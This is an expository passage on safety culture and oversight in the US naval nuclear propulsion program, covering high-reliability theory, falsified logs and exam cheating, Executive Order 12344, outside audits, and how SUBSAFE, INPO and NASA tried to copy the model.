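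Paul Bierly and J.-C. Spender applied these ideas to nuclear submarines in a 1995 article, *Culture and High Reliability Organizations*. They argued that long, shared training gives the crew a common body of knowledge, much of it unwritten. Crew members can then predict what the others will do and notice when something is wrong, which they couldn't do with a rulebook alone. They also thought the culture supports the formal chain of command and makes up for some of its rigidity.

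Both of them had served in submarines, and they relied partly on that experience. It gave them access that few researchers have, and classification would have made an ordinary field study very difficult. But it also means their article proposes an explanation for why a successful organization might be safe, and doesn't test it. They didn't compare good crews with bad ones or measure the culture. The Berkeley group had a similar problem, because it chose organizations that were already known for being reliable. A study of well-run organizations can't show whether badly run ones have the same habits.

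In Talking About Organizations' *Summary of Episode 11 on Bierly and Spender*, one speaker, drawing on his own experience with high-risk systems, thought Bierly and Spender had missed a good deal. His list of omissions includes a questioning attitude to balance strict obedience, backup from the rest of the watch, outside audits, critiques after an event and the letters to the admiral. These omissions are serious because these practices are the most likely to reveal a hidden error.

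In a better-designed follow-up, *Innovation and Learning in High-Reliability Organizations*, Bierly, Gallagher and Spender (2008) examined American and Russian attack submarines from 1970 to 2000. They credit the US Navy with a "platform strategy" of introducing new technology in modules while keeping the overall design stable. That fits the program's habit of building one reactor plant many times. But the study covers only two navies, which differed in money, politics and much else, so it is hard to say how much the strategy contributed.

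### The case against strict organizations

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that no culture can make some technologies safe. In a nuclear plant, small faults can combine in ways nobody predicted and spread faster than the operators can work out what is happening. More safety devices may help, but they also add parts that can interact. Perrow called the resulting accidents "normal" because they come from the nature of the system, even if they are rare.

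Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested the two views on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The forces that handled the weapons had discipline, backup systems and constant training. They had never had an accidental nuclear detonation, but Sagan found a series of close calls. One night during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence. He shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which was connected to other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong signal, which sent pilots to their nuclear-armed aircraft. An officer stopped them on the runway.

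Sagan also argued that strict organizations have strong reasons to hide such events, because an honest report can end an officer's career or embarrass the unit. Intense loyalty and isolation from outsiders, which many people regard as sources of military reliability, make it easier for a group to protect itself. If he is right, an organization can have a clean record partly because its members have learned not to report these events.

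Perrow's argument is hard to test against the naval record because the program's plants are simpler than large commercial ones, which should reduce unexpected interactions, and because a rare accident could still happen. Sagan's argument is easier to test, since people in the program have hidden smaller failures and the Navy has eventually found some of them.

### Hampton and Charleston

For more than a month in 2007, sailors on the attack submarine USS Hampton skipped required daily checks of the reactor's water chemistry and invented the results. A routine inspection uncovered this in September. The Navy said the reactor was undamaged and nobody had been in danger. It disciplined at least six crew members and removed the captain in October. It announced little about any other changes.

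The skipped checks help engineers control the water's chemistry to limit corrosion. They can also detect radioactivity in the water, which can be an early sign of damaged fuel, as it was at Britain's land prototype in 2012. Hampton's fuel was probably undamaged, but for more than a month the crew would have been less likely to notice any damage. The ship's own supervisors apparently accepted the false entries, so their review failed too. An outside inspection then caught the problem, more or less as Rickover intended.

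The Charleston case is worse for the program. In February 2014, the Navy announced that experienced enlisted instructors at its nuclear training site in Charleston, South Carolina, had cheated on a written exam. The exam was part of qualifying as engineering watch supervisor, the senior enlisted job on a watch. A sailor at the site had reported being offered the answers, and the Navy went public almost at once, estimating that 20 to 30 people were involved.

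That August, Admiral John Richardson, then the program's director, told the Associated Press that the cheating had gone on for at least seven years. The Navy was expelling at least 34 sailors, and another 10 were under criminal investigation. It also removed the commander of the training unit, retested other staff and said it would control the exams more tightly. Richardson's investigators didn't find that the cheating had made the reactors unsafe. To qualify, sailors had to pass written exams and also show that they could do the job. Still, the sailors who cheated were teaching new operators to follow the rules.

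By 1979 the prototypes kept a bank of exam questions and answers, with rules on how often instructors could reuse a question. A bank helps keep standards consistent, but anyone who copies it has the answers to future exams. Rickover's staff seem to have understood the general risk of cheating, since they embossed signatures and gave every student a different final exam. Oral boards are harder to cheat on because examiners can ask follow-up questions.

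From the seven years, we can roughly estimate how well outside audits could detect this kind of cheating. Suppose the site had one serious audit a year, each with the same independent chance *p* of finding it. The chance that all seven missed it is (1 − *p*)^7, which is at least 5 percent only if *p* is no higher than about 35 percent. The audits probably weren't independent, since inspectors who look in the same places tend to miss the same things. In that case, even fairly good auditors could have missed the cheating every year, and more audits of the same kind wouldn't have helped much.

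In late 2010 the Navy also found that sailors on the submarine USS Memphis had been sharing exam answers, and it removed about a tenth of the crew. Christopher Brownfield, a former submarine officer, described the same practice on his own boat in *My Nuclear Family*, a memoir published that year. He had left the Navy disillusioned, so he may have exaggerated how common it was. But the Navy probably did not catch every case.

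Sagan's account fits most of this. Dozens of sailors at Charleston took part over the years, and the others who must have known apparently kept quiet. Strict standards may even have encouraged the cheating, because sailors working very long hours could lose their place in the program by failing one more exam. But the high-reliability researchers can point to the sailor who finally came forward, as the program had taught people to do when they found a fault, and to the senior officers who acted on his report and made it public within days.

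These failures all involved logs or exam papers, which are easy to fake because a false entry looks just like a true one. They give reason to doubt paper evidence of the crews' competence, such as high exam scores or months of perfect logs, unless someone outside the crew has checked it against the plant. There is little reason to extend that doubt to the claim that no core has ever melted, since a melted core would be much harder to hide.

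## Two departments, one director, and the outsiders allowed to check

Naval Reactors checks the crews, the shipyards and the laboratories, and it needs to be checked too. In practice, having the director answer to two departments has protected him from his superiors at least as much as it has exposed him to them, although admirers of the program usually say this dual accountability provides the necessary check. Most of the outside checking came from advisers, auditors and environmental inspectors, few of whom could make the program do anything.

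### Executive Order 12344

For more than 30 years the arrangement depended largely on Rickover and on agreements between the agencies. President Reagan formalized it in Executive Order 12344 (Reagan Library, 1982), which took effect on February 1, 1982, the day after Rickover retired. The order's stated aim was to preserve the program's existing structure, policies and practices.

| Section | What it provides |
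|---|---|
| 1 | There is one program, with a unit in the Navy and a unit in the Department of Energy. |
| 2 | The same person heads both units and must have a technical background and experience in naval nuclear propulsion. The director can be a civilian or a naval officer. |
| 3 | The two secretaries appoint the director for eight years, with the president's approval. They can end or extend the term only if both agree. |
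| 4 | An officer who becomes director gets a nomination for the rank of full admiral. |
| 5 | In the Department of Energy, the director supervises the laboratories and prototypes, and is responsible for naval reactors from research to disposal. |
| 6 | The director reports to the energy secretary through an assistant secretary, but can also go to the secretary directly. |
| 7 | In the Navy, the director supervises all technical work on nuclear propulsion and has a say over who operates the plants. |
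| 8 | The director is also responsible for reactor safety within the Navy. |
| 9 | The director reports to the chief of naval operations and can go directly to the Navy secretary. |
| 10 | The order takes effect on February 1, 1982. |

The rule on removal is the most unusual part. A Navy secretary frustrated by repeated reports that a ship isn't ready can't fire the director unless the energy secretary agrees. But the president can replace either secretary, so the rule protects the director from one secretary acting alone, but probably not from a president determined to remove the director.

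An eight-year term also lets a director outlast most of the officials who might want a shortcut. Most directors since Rickover have served between six and a little over eight years, but John Richardson, who dealt with the Charleston cheating, left after less than three years to become chief of naval operations.

A side effect of the qualification rule is that the director is almost certain to be an insider, since hardly anyone gets experience in naval nuclear propulsion except by working in the program. That keeps out political appointees who know nothing about reactors, but also competent engineers from elsewhere who might question how the program does things.

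Sections 5 and 8 use the same words to give the director the power of "prescribing and enforcing standards and regulations" for reactor safety in both departments. The director therefore writes the safety rules, enforces them and runs the organization that must follow them. The same sections put the director in charge of the program's security and public information. No section provides for an outside inspector.

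A president can normally revoke an earlier president's executive order, but a one-sentence law that Congress enacted in October 1984 keeps this one in force "until changed by law." The sentence was first placed in a note in Title 42 of the U.S. Code. In 2003 Congress moved it to Title 50, on national defense, where it became section 2511, *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program*.

It moved again in the defense act for fiscal year 2026. The White House's *Congressional Bill S. 1071 Signed into Law* (2025) dates the signing to December 18, 2025. According to an editors' note in the U.S. Code, section 3111 of that act repealed the Title 50 entry and restated it as 10 U.S.C. 6102, among the laws on the armed forces. The new entry, the U.S. Code's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025), repeats the old sentence word for word. Congress's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025)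 also moved other nuclear defense laws into Title 10, so the move looks like tidying up rather than a change of policy.

The only real change to the order came in 1999, when Congress created the National Nuclear Security Administration inside the Department of Energy. The U.S. Code's *Deputy Administrator for Naval Reactors* makes the director a deputy head of that agency who reports to the energy secretary through its administrator. The director kept the right to go to the secretary directly.

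### What the second post was for

Rickover first used his two posts to get around refusals. Later he used his civilian post to gain control over people in the Navy.

As an engineering officer, Rickover had no naval authority over the officers who commanded ships. Duncan explains that Rickover got it through the Atomic Energy Commission, which held him responsible for the safe operation of its reactors. Rickover argued that he therefore had to train the people who would operate them, and that he had to interview officers to know whether they could handle the training. The Navy's personnel bureau kept the right to nominate candidates, but no officer could hope to command a nuclear ship unless Rickover had accepted him.

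The yearly examinations of ships' crews worked in a similar way. By the mid-1960s there were too many ships for headquarters to examine, and officers from the fleet had to take over. Rickover was reluctant to trust another group with safety. His deputy, William Wegner, used the commission's mandate to work out a plan in which fleet officers ran the examinations but Rickover chose each officer.

In both cases a civilian agency's authority gave Rickover more control inside the Navy. Clear cases of either department using its authority to restrain him are much harder to find.

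The second post probably helped safety, though, because an admiral who wanted a ship at sea couldn't simply order the reactor's safety official to agree. K-27's officers could appeal only to the Soviet naval command, which overruled them.

### Two bosses and one person to blame

An arrangement that makes two departments responsible for the same reactors seems to break Rickover's rule that one named person must be responsible.

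The two departments share one director and don't divide the work. A question about a naval reactor's safety goes to the same person whichever department it starts in. The director also has the same safety duty in both, which leaves no gap between them where a problem could be missed. At SL-1, by contrast, several offices divided the responsibility.

But the two departments share responsibility for supervising the director, and Rickover's rule applies to them too. The energy secretary can assume the Navy would notice a dangerous ship, while the Navy secretary can assume the Energy Department understands the reactors. Both depend on the director's staff for most of what they know, so if the director is wrong about a reactor, both secretaries are likely to be wrong in the same way.

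### Reviewers with clearances

The first outside experts to see the designs belonged to an advisory committee on reactor safety that the Atomic Energy Commission set up in the fall of 1947. About ten years later it became a statutory body, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. Rickover's engineers showed the committee the details of the land prototypes and the ships' reactors. Duncan writes that the engineers prepared meticulously because nothing could have hurt them more than an adverse report.

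The committee concluded that the Navy could run its reactors without undue risk as long as the reactors met the technical standards and Naval Reactors stayed responsible for training the operators. The second condition suited Rickover because it gave him the support of outside safety experts in his argument with the Navy over who should choose and train its officers.

No law required these reviews. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO, 1991), outside agencies reviewed every prototype design because Naval Reactors asked them to. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission continued the practice after it took over civilian reactor licensing in 1975. The commission can deny a commercial plant a license or order it to shut down, but it has no such power over a naval reactor. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which Congress created in 1988 to oversee the nuclear weapons plants,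 has no authority over Naval Reactors either.

The voluntary reviews did lead to changes. When the regulators objected that one prototype would release too much radiation in certain accidents, Naval Reactors had it modified. Another prototype, in Idaho, failed a siting rule that limits the dose at the edge of the site, assuming that 15 percent of the reactor's fission products escape. The regulators accepted it anyway because almost nobody lived nearby and the emergency plans were good enough. The decision was reasonable, but outsiders had no part in it, whereas the public can ask for a hearing when a commercial plant applies for a license.

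Naval Reactors also learned from the open industry. The regulators send bulletins about pumps, circuit breakers and other parts that have failed in commercial plants. Between January 1988 and August 1990, the Bettis laboratory reviewed 360 of these documents and found 30 that applied to its own reactors. The commercial industry gets much less in return, because most of what the Navy learns about its equipment is secret.

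Congress had much more power than the technical reviewers. Until 1977 the main committee was the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, and the law required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep it "fully and currently informed." Its members could hear secret testimony, cut the program's funding, or change its legal powers. But they were politicians who depended on experts, usually Rickover, to explain naval reactors to them.

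| Outsider | What it could examine | What it could compel |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional committees | Secret testimony and budgets | Testimony, spending limits and changes in the law |
| Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards | Designs and operating plans | Nothing directly, though a bad report would have hurt |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Designs and modifications that Naval Reactors submitted | Nothing |
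| Congressional auditors | Classified records, designs and land sites | Nothing, though they reported to Congress |
| Federal and state environmental agencies | Waste and discharges at land sites, and harbor water | Permit conditions and cleanup |
| Foreign governments | Water and air around visiting ships | A ship's exclusion from port |

### Refusing a ship

Foreign governments can't see the reactor designs, but they can keep the ships out. American nuclear warships visit ports in more than 50 countries and dependencies, and each host has to accept the Navy's safety assurances. New Zealand has barred nuclear-powered ships by law since 1987.

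Japan did its own monitoring. On May 6, 1968, a Japanese government boat was circling the submarine USS Swordfish in the port of Sasebo when its instruments recorded unusually high radioactivity. Ten minutes later the boat returned to the same spot and the reading was normal. Even the high reading was only one-thousandth of the acceptable level under international guidelines, but it suggested that the submarine might have discharged radioactive water.

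Three investigators, all from Naval Reactors, flew to Tokyo. Other officials from the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission met Swordfish at sea, examined her records and questioned the crew. Samples of water and of the harbor bottom showed nothing abnormal. Nobody ever found out what caused the reading, though Duncan mentions radar, welding, a bump to the instruments and waste from a hospital upriver as possible causes. The investigators still declared without reservation that the submarine hadn't discharged anything.

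They may well have been right, but they were judging their own program and were more certain than an unexplained reading justified. Japan suspended visits by nuclear ships until October, although Duncan attributes this to political pressure. A government with a small boat and a radiation detector could keep American submarines out of its ports for months, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could not have done.

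### The auditors' visit

The most thorough outside examination on the public record began in August 1989, when Representative Mike Synar, chair of a House subcommittee on energy and the environment, asked GAO to investigate complaints about the Knolls laboratory. The allegations included excessive radiation exposure, an unsafe reactor design, asbestos and improper waste disposal. GAO (1980) had already examined 17 similar allegations from two former instructors at the Windsor prototype in Connecticut, who described leaking valves, asbestos dust and frequent malfunctions.

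The new investigation ran from January 1990 to February 1991. GAO reports that its staff had full access from Naval Reactors and read thousands of classified documents. GAO's own nuclear engineer studied the reactor designs. The team also wrote to more than 4,000 people at Knolls and its subcontractors, inviting anyone who knew of a problem to talk to them outside working hours.

That was a sensible precaution, because an organization can choose what to show its auditors. After Rickover's own inspectors watched a shipyard worker take an oral exam, he asked how they knew the yard hadn't sent its best people.

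The auditors found no basis for the claim that conditions were unsafe. They judged the prototypes' safety measures consistent with the requirements for commercial plants. The nine prototypes had run for 247 reactor-years without damaging their fuel, though by the rule of three, that record is too short to exclude a rate of one accident every 82 reactor-years.

The auditors' reading of incident reports is better evidence, because such reports can reveal a near-accident. There were more than 12,000 reports from the prototypes, and the auditors read over 1,700. Most of the incidents were minor, and none involved damaged fuel. In one, a student pulled the wrong fuses and caused a scram.

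The auditors read every report on certain safety systems, and every report since 1983 that the program had marked as more significant than the rest. They were therefore much less likely to miss every report of fuel damage than if they had picked reports at random. They had to rely on the program's labels, but it seems unlikely that anyone would have labeled damaged fuel as a minor problem. In a random sample, each report would have had about a 14 percent chance of being included, so the chance of missing all of *K* reports of fuel damage would have been about 0.86^*K*. That stays above 5 percent until *K* reaches 20, so a random sample could fairly easily have missed a dozen.

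The auditors also looked for documents that the program had classified to avoid embarrassment, and questioned 11. Naval Reactors' own classifiers agreed that six shouldn't have been classified and lowered the marking on two more. The questionable secrets included a crane that high winds had moved ten feet along its tracks and a mild shock that an employee had received from a vending machine. But reports about asbestos, chemical spills and radioactive contamination were unclassified. This is good evidence against a systematic cover-up, although the documents weren't a random sample. GAO concluded that the program classified too much out of caution, and that its secrecy had contributed to public mistrust.

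GAO (1991) testified about its Naval Reactors findings that April. Its witness recalled many earlier appearances about the Department of Energy's problems, but called Naval Reactors "a positive program in DOE." GAO's report made no recommendations.

The investigation covered the laboratories and the land prototypes, not the ships, where most of the reactors are. A ship's reactor resembles a prototype, but its crew works with fewer instructors and has to worry about flooding and combat. If the auditors had found something wrong, they could only have told Congress, because they had no power to order changes.

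Environmental agencies could insist on compliance. New York State inspectors visited Knolls and its Kesselring prototype site 24 times between January 1988 and June 1990, including surprise visits, and found nothing they had to report. In July 1990 Pennsylvania cited Bettis for polluting groundwater with chemicals it had disposed of in the past. This ordinary outside regulation worked despite the secrecy because inspectors could test water and soil without knowing how the reactor worked. GAO notes that Naval Reactors had only recently let some of these agencies in.

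### What the annual reports let outsiders check

The program publishes unclassified reports on its radioactive releases and its workers' radiation doses. The environmental series goes back to 1959, although few people outside the government saw it before 1965. The series on doses began in 1978, partly in response to a newspaper story.

In 1977 Thomas Najarian, a blood specialist at a veterans' hospital in Boston, examined a former nuclear welder from the Portsmouth Naval Shipyard who said that many of his coworkers had died young. Najarian went through death certificates with help from the *Boston Globe*. In February 1978 the paper reported his estimate that 22 of the yard's nuclear workers had died of leukemia, when he would have expected five.

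Rickover testified to a House subcommittee nine days later. He described the strict controls on radiation in the shipyards and gave figures showing doses far below the national limit. Near the end of the year, an antinuclear group obtained an inspection report that he had signed two months before testifying. The report was highly critical of radiation control at Portsmouth. Paul Rogers, the subcommittee's chairman, asked him to explain the difference.

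Duncan thinks the explanation was simply that the yard met the federal rules and Rickover thought it could do better. That is believable, since Rickover was rarely satisfied. But a congressional committee had been examining radiation at that shipyard, and it learned about his criticism from activists.

Najarian's alarm turned out to be mistaken. Once he had more complete data from the Navy's records, he told a Senate subcommittee in June 1979 that he couldn't confirm his findings. A federal study in December 1980 found no excess of leukemia among the exposed workers. If the Navy had already been publishing its dose figures, outsiders might have been able to judge his claim sooner.

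Outsiders can check the environmental reports more easily than the reports on workers' radiation doses. Anyone with the right equipment can test harbor water, as the Environmental Protection Agency has done, but no outsider can measure a shipyard worker's past dose. Still, the laboratories and prototypes periodically tell their workers their own results, so large-scale falsification of the dose records would be hard to keep quiet when thousands of people each know a small part of the total. GAO also checked the records of 153 of these workers and found nothing that needed changing.

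The reports contain very little about the danger of a serious accident. They omit how often safety equipment failed a test, how many crews did badly in their examinations, and how close reactors came to their limits. The program has this information and could publish some of it as totals without describing any component. The program also has some choice about whether to publish, as the four-year gap in its general report showed.

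### Removing Rickover

Edward Beach, in his foreword to Duncan's book, calls Congress the real source of Rickover's power. In 1953 the Navy's selection board passed Rickover over for promotion to admiral, which would have forced him to retire two years before Nautilus went to sea. The Senate responded by holding up the Navy's whole list of new admirals. Navy Secretary Robert Anderson then convened a special board, which promoted Rickover. Beach writes that outside pressure has never overturned such a forced retirement for anyone else.

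Congress probably saved the program, or at least Rickover, who ran it. After that, it wasn't a neutral judge of his work. Beach says Rickover was always deferential to members of Congress, while he bullied officers and company executives. Rickover also made himself hard to replace by getting rid of any potential successor as soon as one emerged.

Rickover passed the normal retirement age in the 1960s and stayed on through a series of two-year extensions. According to Beach, he became more irascible and unpredictable every year and made no allowance for his failing powers. John Lehman, who became Navy secretary in 1981 at 38, persuaded Reagan not to extend him again. One of his reasons was a sea trial that July, when the crew of the submarine La Jolla briefly lost control of her depth during a test that Rickover, then 81, was directing. Rickover formally worked for both departments, but neither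 had managed to replace him earlier.

The new order gave later directors a fixed term, which was an improvement. But it still sets no limit on age or extensions, so two friendly secretaries could in principle keep a director for decades.

In 1985 Lehman censured Rickover for taking gifts from General Dynamics, the company that owned Electric Boat. A Navy board had found that Rickover received $67,628 in gifts, including jewelry, over 16 years. Lehman also fined the company ten times that amount. Rickover admitted taking gifts but said they had never influenced his decisions. His fierce opposition to General Dynamics' claims for extra payment on submarines lends his denial some support.

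The gifts still broke the kind of rule he imposed on everyone else. Yang quotes him telling a project officer that even the officer's dogs must not make friends with a contractor's dogs. The accusations came after Rickover had retired, from Takis Veliotis, a former head of Electric Boat who had fled to Greece to escape criminal charges. Rickover's supervisors had apparently missed the gifts or let them pass for years. There is no evidence that the gifts made any reactor less safe, but they do show that his supervisors watched him much less closely than he watched his staff.

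### Oversight or trust

The program now has independent oversight of its waste and pollution. State inspectors can arrive unannounced, take their own samples and cite a laboratory for breaking the law.

Outside oversight of the reactors themselves is closer to well-informed trust. The safety advisers, the regulators and GAO's engineer could understand the designs, but none of them could stop a reactor. Congress and the president could, but they depended on Naval Reactors for most of their technical information. GAO came closest to combining technical understanding with the power to act, because it had full access, its own technical staff and reported directly to Congress. But investigations like the one in 1990 were rare, and a member of Congress had to request them.

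The "well-informed" part has some basis, because experts with no stake in the program reviewed its designs, and Naval Reactors changed at least one reactor in response. An outside regulator with full powers does not guarantee safety, since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had licensed Three Mile Island. Rickover's case for a single responsible person is a good reason not to give an outsider part of the director's job, but a much weaker objection to an inspector whose only power is to order a reactor shut down.

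The arrangement also depended on Naval Reactors voluntarily sending its designs to the regulators and acting on their objections. There is no public case of the director rejecting a warning from outside experts that a reactor was unsafe, so nobody knows whether anyone would have overruled him in time.

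## What happened when others copied the model

In the article that Yang reprinted, Rickover recalls a senior military officer who was about to take over a large federal agency and wanted half an hour of his time to learn how to run it. Rickover told the officer that he could not learn to be king in half an hour.

Other organizations have spent years trying to copy Naval Reactors. Their attempts are the best available evidence on whether its methods work elsewhere, because the program's own record doesn't show how much of its safety came from its methods rather than its reactors, budget or founder. The most useful cases are the Navy's safety program for submarine hulls, the commercial nuclear industry, the Space Shuttle and the nuclear weapons plants. The evidence is limited because each organization changed several things at once and none had a comparison group.

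### Submarine hulls

SUBSAFE, which the Navy set up in 1963 after losing Thresher, applies to parts of the submarine that Rickover's office didn't control. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003) gave Congress the figures behind the program. Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During her last shipyard stay, workers tested 145 of them with ultrasound, on the condition that the tests didn't delay the ship, and found that 14 percent were substandard. If the rest were similar, she sailed with more than 400 substandard joints.

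SUBSAFE covers only the structures and systems that keep water out of a submarine or help it recover from flooding. The Navy certifies their design, materials, fabrication and testing. Each step must produce a signed record, such as a weld form or a pressure-test result, which the Navy calls objective quality evidence. The Navy won't certify work without that record, no matter who did it or how well. Anyone who later opens a certified system must document the repair and the tests that followed. Some parts also need inspections at fixed intervals, and the Navy can forbid a submarine to dive if these are overdue.

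Before a submarine's sea trials, auditors examine a sample of the work done on it. They also visit each shipyard, engineering office and fleet organization to check its procedures, and they audit the Navy's own headquarters. NASA (2002) compared these audits to drilling a core sample. The auditors pick one critical component and ask who installed it, who inspected it, whether those people had the right training, and where the test results are for the batch of metal it was made from.

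Three offices must then agree that the submarine can go to sea. The program manager is responsible for cost and schedule, the technical authority is in charge of the requirements, and the safety office runs the audits. Any of them can stop the certification until someone resolves the problem, and the program manager can't waive a requirement alone. According to NASA, the principle of "no certification, no submarine" also protects the safety office from budget cuts.

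From 1915 to 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, or one every three years. It has lost one since, Scorpion in 1968, which didn't have SUBSAFE certification. NAVSEA, the Navy command that builds and maintains ships, still reports that no certified submarine has ever been lost.

That comparison somewhat overstates SUBSAFE's effect, because the earlier period includes some very primitive submarines. From the end of the Second World War until SUBSAFE began, the Navy lost three submarines: Cochino after a battery explosion in 1949, Stickleback after a collision in 1958, and Thresher. At that rate, one every six years, it would have lost about ten more by now, so the improvement is large even against this fairer baseline. But SUBSAFE is meant to prevent losses like Thresher's and probably wouldn't have prevented the other two, so better submarines and better crews must account for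 some of the improvement.

One accident provides some more direct evidence that the standards help. In 2005, the submarine San Francisco hit an undersea mountain at high speed. The impact crushed its bow and ruptured ballast tanks, and one sailor died of his injuries. But the pressure hull held and the submarine surfaced.

SUBSAFE also weakened over time. In the mid-1980s, after some certified components failed, the Navy sent senior reviewers to its submarine facilities. Sullivan says they found complacency after years of success, and people who had begun to treat firm requirements as goals. These reviews were part of the reason the Navy found the decline before it lost a submarine. SUBSAFE had no independent safety office until September 1985, 22 years after the program began.

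The audits missed a worse problem at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, where head metallurgist Elaine Thomas spent about 30 years falsifying test results for steel that went into Navy submarines. The false results covered at least 240 batches, about half of the steel the foundry made for the Navy. A colleague noticed suspicious records in 2017, and Thomas pleaded guilty in 2021. As with the Navy's faked exams and chemistry logs, the records alone were not reliable. An auditor learns little by tracing a component back to a signed test result unless someone also retests the metal.

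### Commercial reactors after Three Mile Island

In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant whose reactor came from the same manufacturer as Three Mile Island's, and the operators wrongly cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was at low power, and they recovered. An engineer at the manufacturer warned colleagues that the same thing could happen again with worse results, but nobody passed the warning to the crew at Three Mile Island, who made the same error 18 months after the Davis-Besse incident. Both were openly licensed commercial plants, so openness alone was not enough to spread the lesson.

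The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979 to set higher standards and make plants learn from each other. Its first chief executive, Eugene Wilkinson, had been the first captain of *Nautilus*, and his successor, Zack Pate, also came from the nuclear Navy. The political scientist Joseph Rees tells INPO's early history in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title means that an accident at one company's plant could ruin all the others.

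INPO copied the Navy's demanding inspections, its attention to training and its habit of studying small faults. Every year or two it sends a team, including experienced people on loan from other companies, to each plant for about two weeks. The team watches the operators and maintenance crews and compares their work with the best practice in the industry, a higher standard than the law requires. INPO also collects reports of faults from all the plants, warns the others about the serious ones, and checks on later visits whether they have acted.

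INPO grades each plant from 1, the best, to 5. It keeps the grades from the public, but the companies' chief executives hear them at a yearly closed meeting. Rees attributes much of INPO's influence to the embarrassment of doing badly in front of one's peers. Poor grades can also cost a company money, because the industry's mutual insurer considers them when it sets premiums.

INPO did not copy Naval Reactors' central authority. It doesn't design plants, approve their budgets or choose their managers, and it can't shut one down. This mattered at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant that INPO had criticized for years with little effect. In March 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner, Philadelphia Electric, a scathing assessment of its management, and the company's two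 top executives left early in 1988. Rees concludes that INPO needs the regulator in the background, and persuasion does seem to work much better when someone else can close the plant.

Commercial plants improved enormously after 1980:

| Measure | 1980 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of maximum possible output | 56% | 66% in 1990, 88% in 2000, usually over 90% since |
| Unplanned automatic scrams per reactor, per year of operation | About 7 | About 1 by the early 1990s |
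| Total worker dose per reactor | About 790 rem | About 52 rem in 2024 |

It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission imposed many new requirements after Three Mile Island, operators gained experience, and some of the worst plants closed. Money also mattered. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that deregulation and consolidation raised plants' operating performance by about 10 percent, mainly through fewer and shorter shutdowns. But the big fall in scrams came before deregulation, while INPO was pressing every plant to reduce them.

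Like the Navy's low worker doses, these measures can look good while a serious fault develops. In March 2002, workers repairing Davis-Besse, a plant whose earlier missed warning was part of the reason INPO was created, found that leaking boric acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining held back the pressurized water. The leak had gone on for years while both INPO and the regulator were overseeing the plant.

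A public-interest group sued for confidential reports that INPO had given the regulator, and in 1992 a federal appeals court let the regulator withhold them. INPO's defenders say that people speak more frankly when their words won't be made public. The industry's improvement shows that safety can get better without public grades. But competitors, an insurer and a regulator with the power to close plants all see information that INPO keeps from the public, and the public can still read the regulator's own inspection reports.

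### NASA before and after Columbia

In August 2002, NASA began studying the Navy's submarine programs at the request of its administrator, Sean O'Keefe, a former Navy secretary. NASA published the first volume of the study on December 20. The study team suggested that NASA set up a safety office with its own funding to check compliance, but doubted that the agency could centralize technical authority as the Navy had.

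In mid-January, 40 people from the Navy were spending a week at Kennedy Space Center as part of the exchange when the shuttle Columbia took off. A piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing 82 seconds after launch. On February 1, the shuttle broke up on its way home, killing all seven astronauts. The study can't count as a failed copy, because NASA hadn't had time to change anything.

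The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) compares NASA with Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE, and NASA differed sharply from both in its use of waivers. The shuttle had 4,222 components whose failure could destroy it and kill the crew, and NASA had waived requirements for 3,233 of them, or 77 percent. More than a third of those waivers had gone ten years without review. NASA had set many requirements as goals and expected designers to miss some of them, according to the second volume of the benchmarking study (NASA, 2003). The Navy preferred to set fewer, achievable requirements and enforced them strictly.

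The board also found that shuttle programs paid for their own safety staff. A program with less money bought less safety support, and the people who were supposed to criticize it depended on it for their jobs. One official at Johnson Space Center held four overlapping roles and had to review his own work. During Columbia's last flight, engineers asked for pictures of the damaged wing, but managers refused. The engineers then had to prove the shuttle was in danger without the pictures that might have shown it. The board thought the managers should have had to show that the shuttle was safe.

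Naval Reactors had made better use of the 1986 loss of the shuttle Challenger than NASA had. From 1996, it taught more than 5,000 of its people about the accident, including how managers had overridden engineers' doubts. NASA had no comparable course, and in May 2003, three months after losing the shuttle Columbia, it sent 45 senior managers to the Navy's.

The board concluded that NASA needed an independent technical authority. This office would own the shuttle's technical requirements, decide on every waiver, get its money from headquarters and have no responsibility for cost or schedule. This arrangement closely resembles SUBSAFE, where the program manager and the technical authority belong to separate organizations. It is less like Naval Reactors, whose director is responsible for both the project and its safety. NASA's team had also noticed this difference and thought Naval Reactors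 was organized more like the shuttle program than like SUBSAFE.

Since the formal separation of powers can't explain Naval Reactors' record, the more important difference from NASA was who made decisions and how. At NASA, a shuttle program manager could overrule the engineering and safety directors, who then had to appeal. At Naval Reactors, important decisions needed the agreement of every relevant technical section, and disputes went to the director, an experienced reactor engineer. NASA could copy the separation by reorganizing, but it would have needed many years to produce managers with that background.

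The board gave one numerical argument for independent checking. It credited the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that reviews Air Force launches, with helping to keep their failure rate to 2.9 percent, compared with 14.6 percent for commercial launches. The two groups may also have differed in their rockets and budgets, so the comparison can't show how much the reviews contributed.

Naval Reactors' director, Admiral Bowman, was more cautious about giving advice. He told the House Science Committee in October 2003 that he wasn't qualified to suggest changes for NASA (*Statement of Admiral F. L. “Skip” Bowman*).

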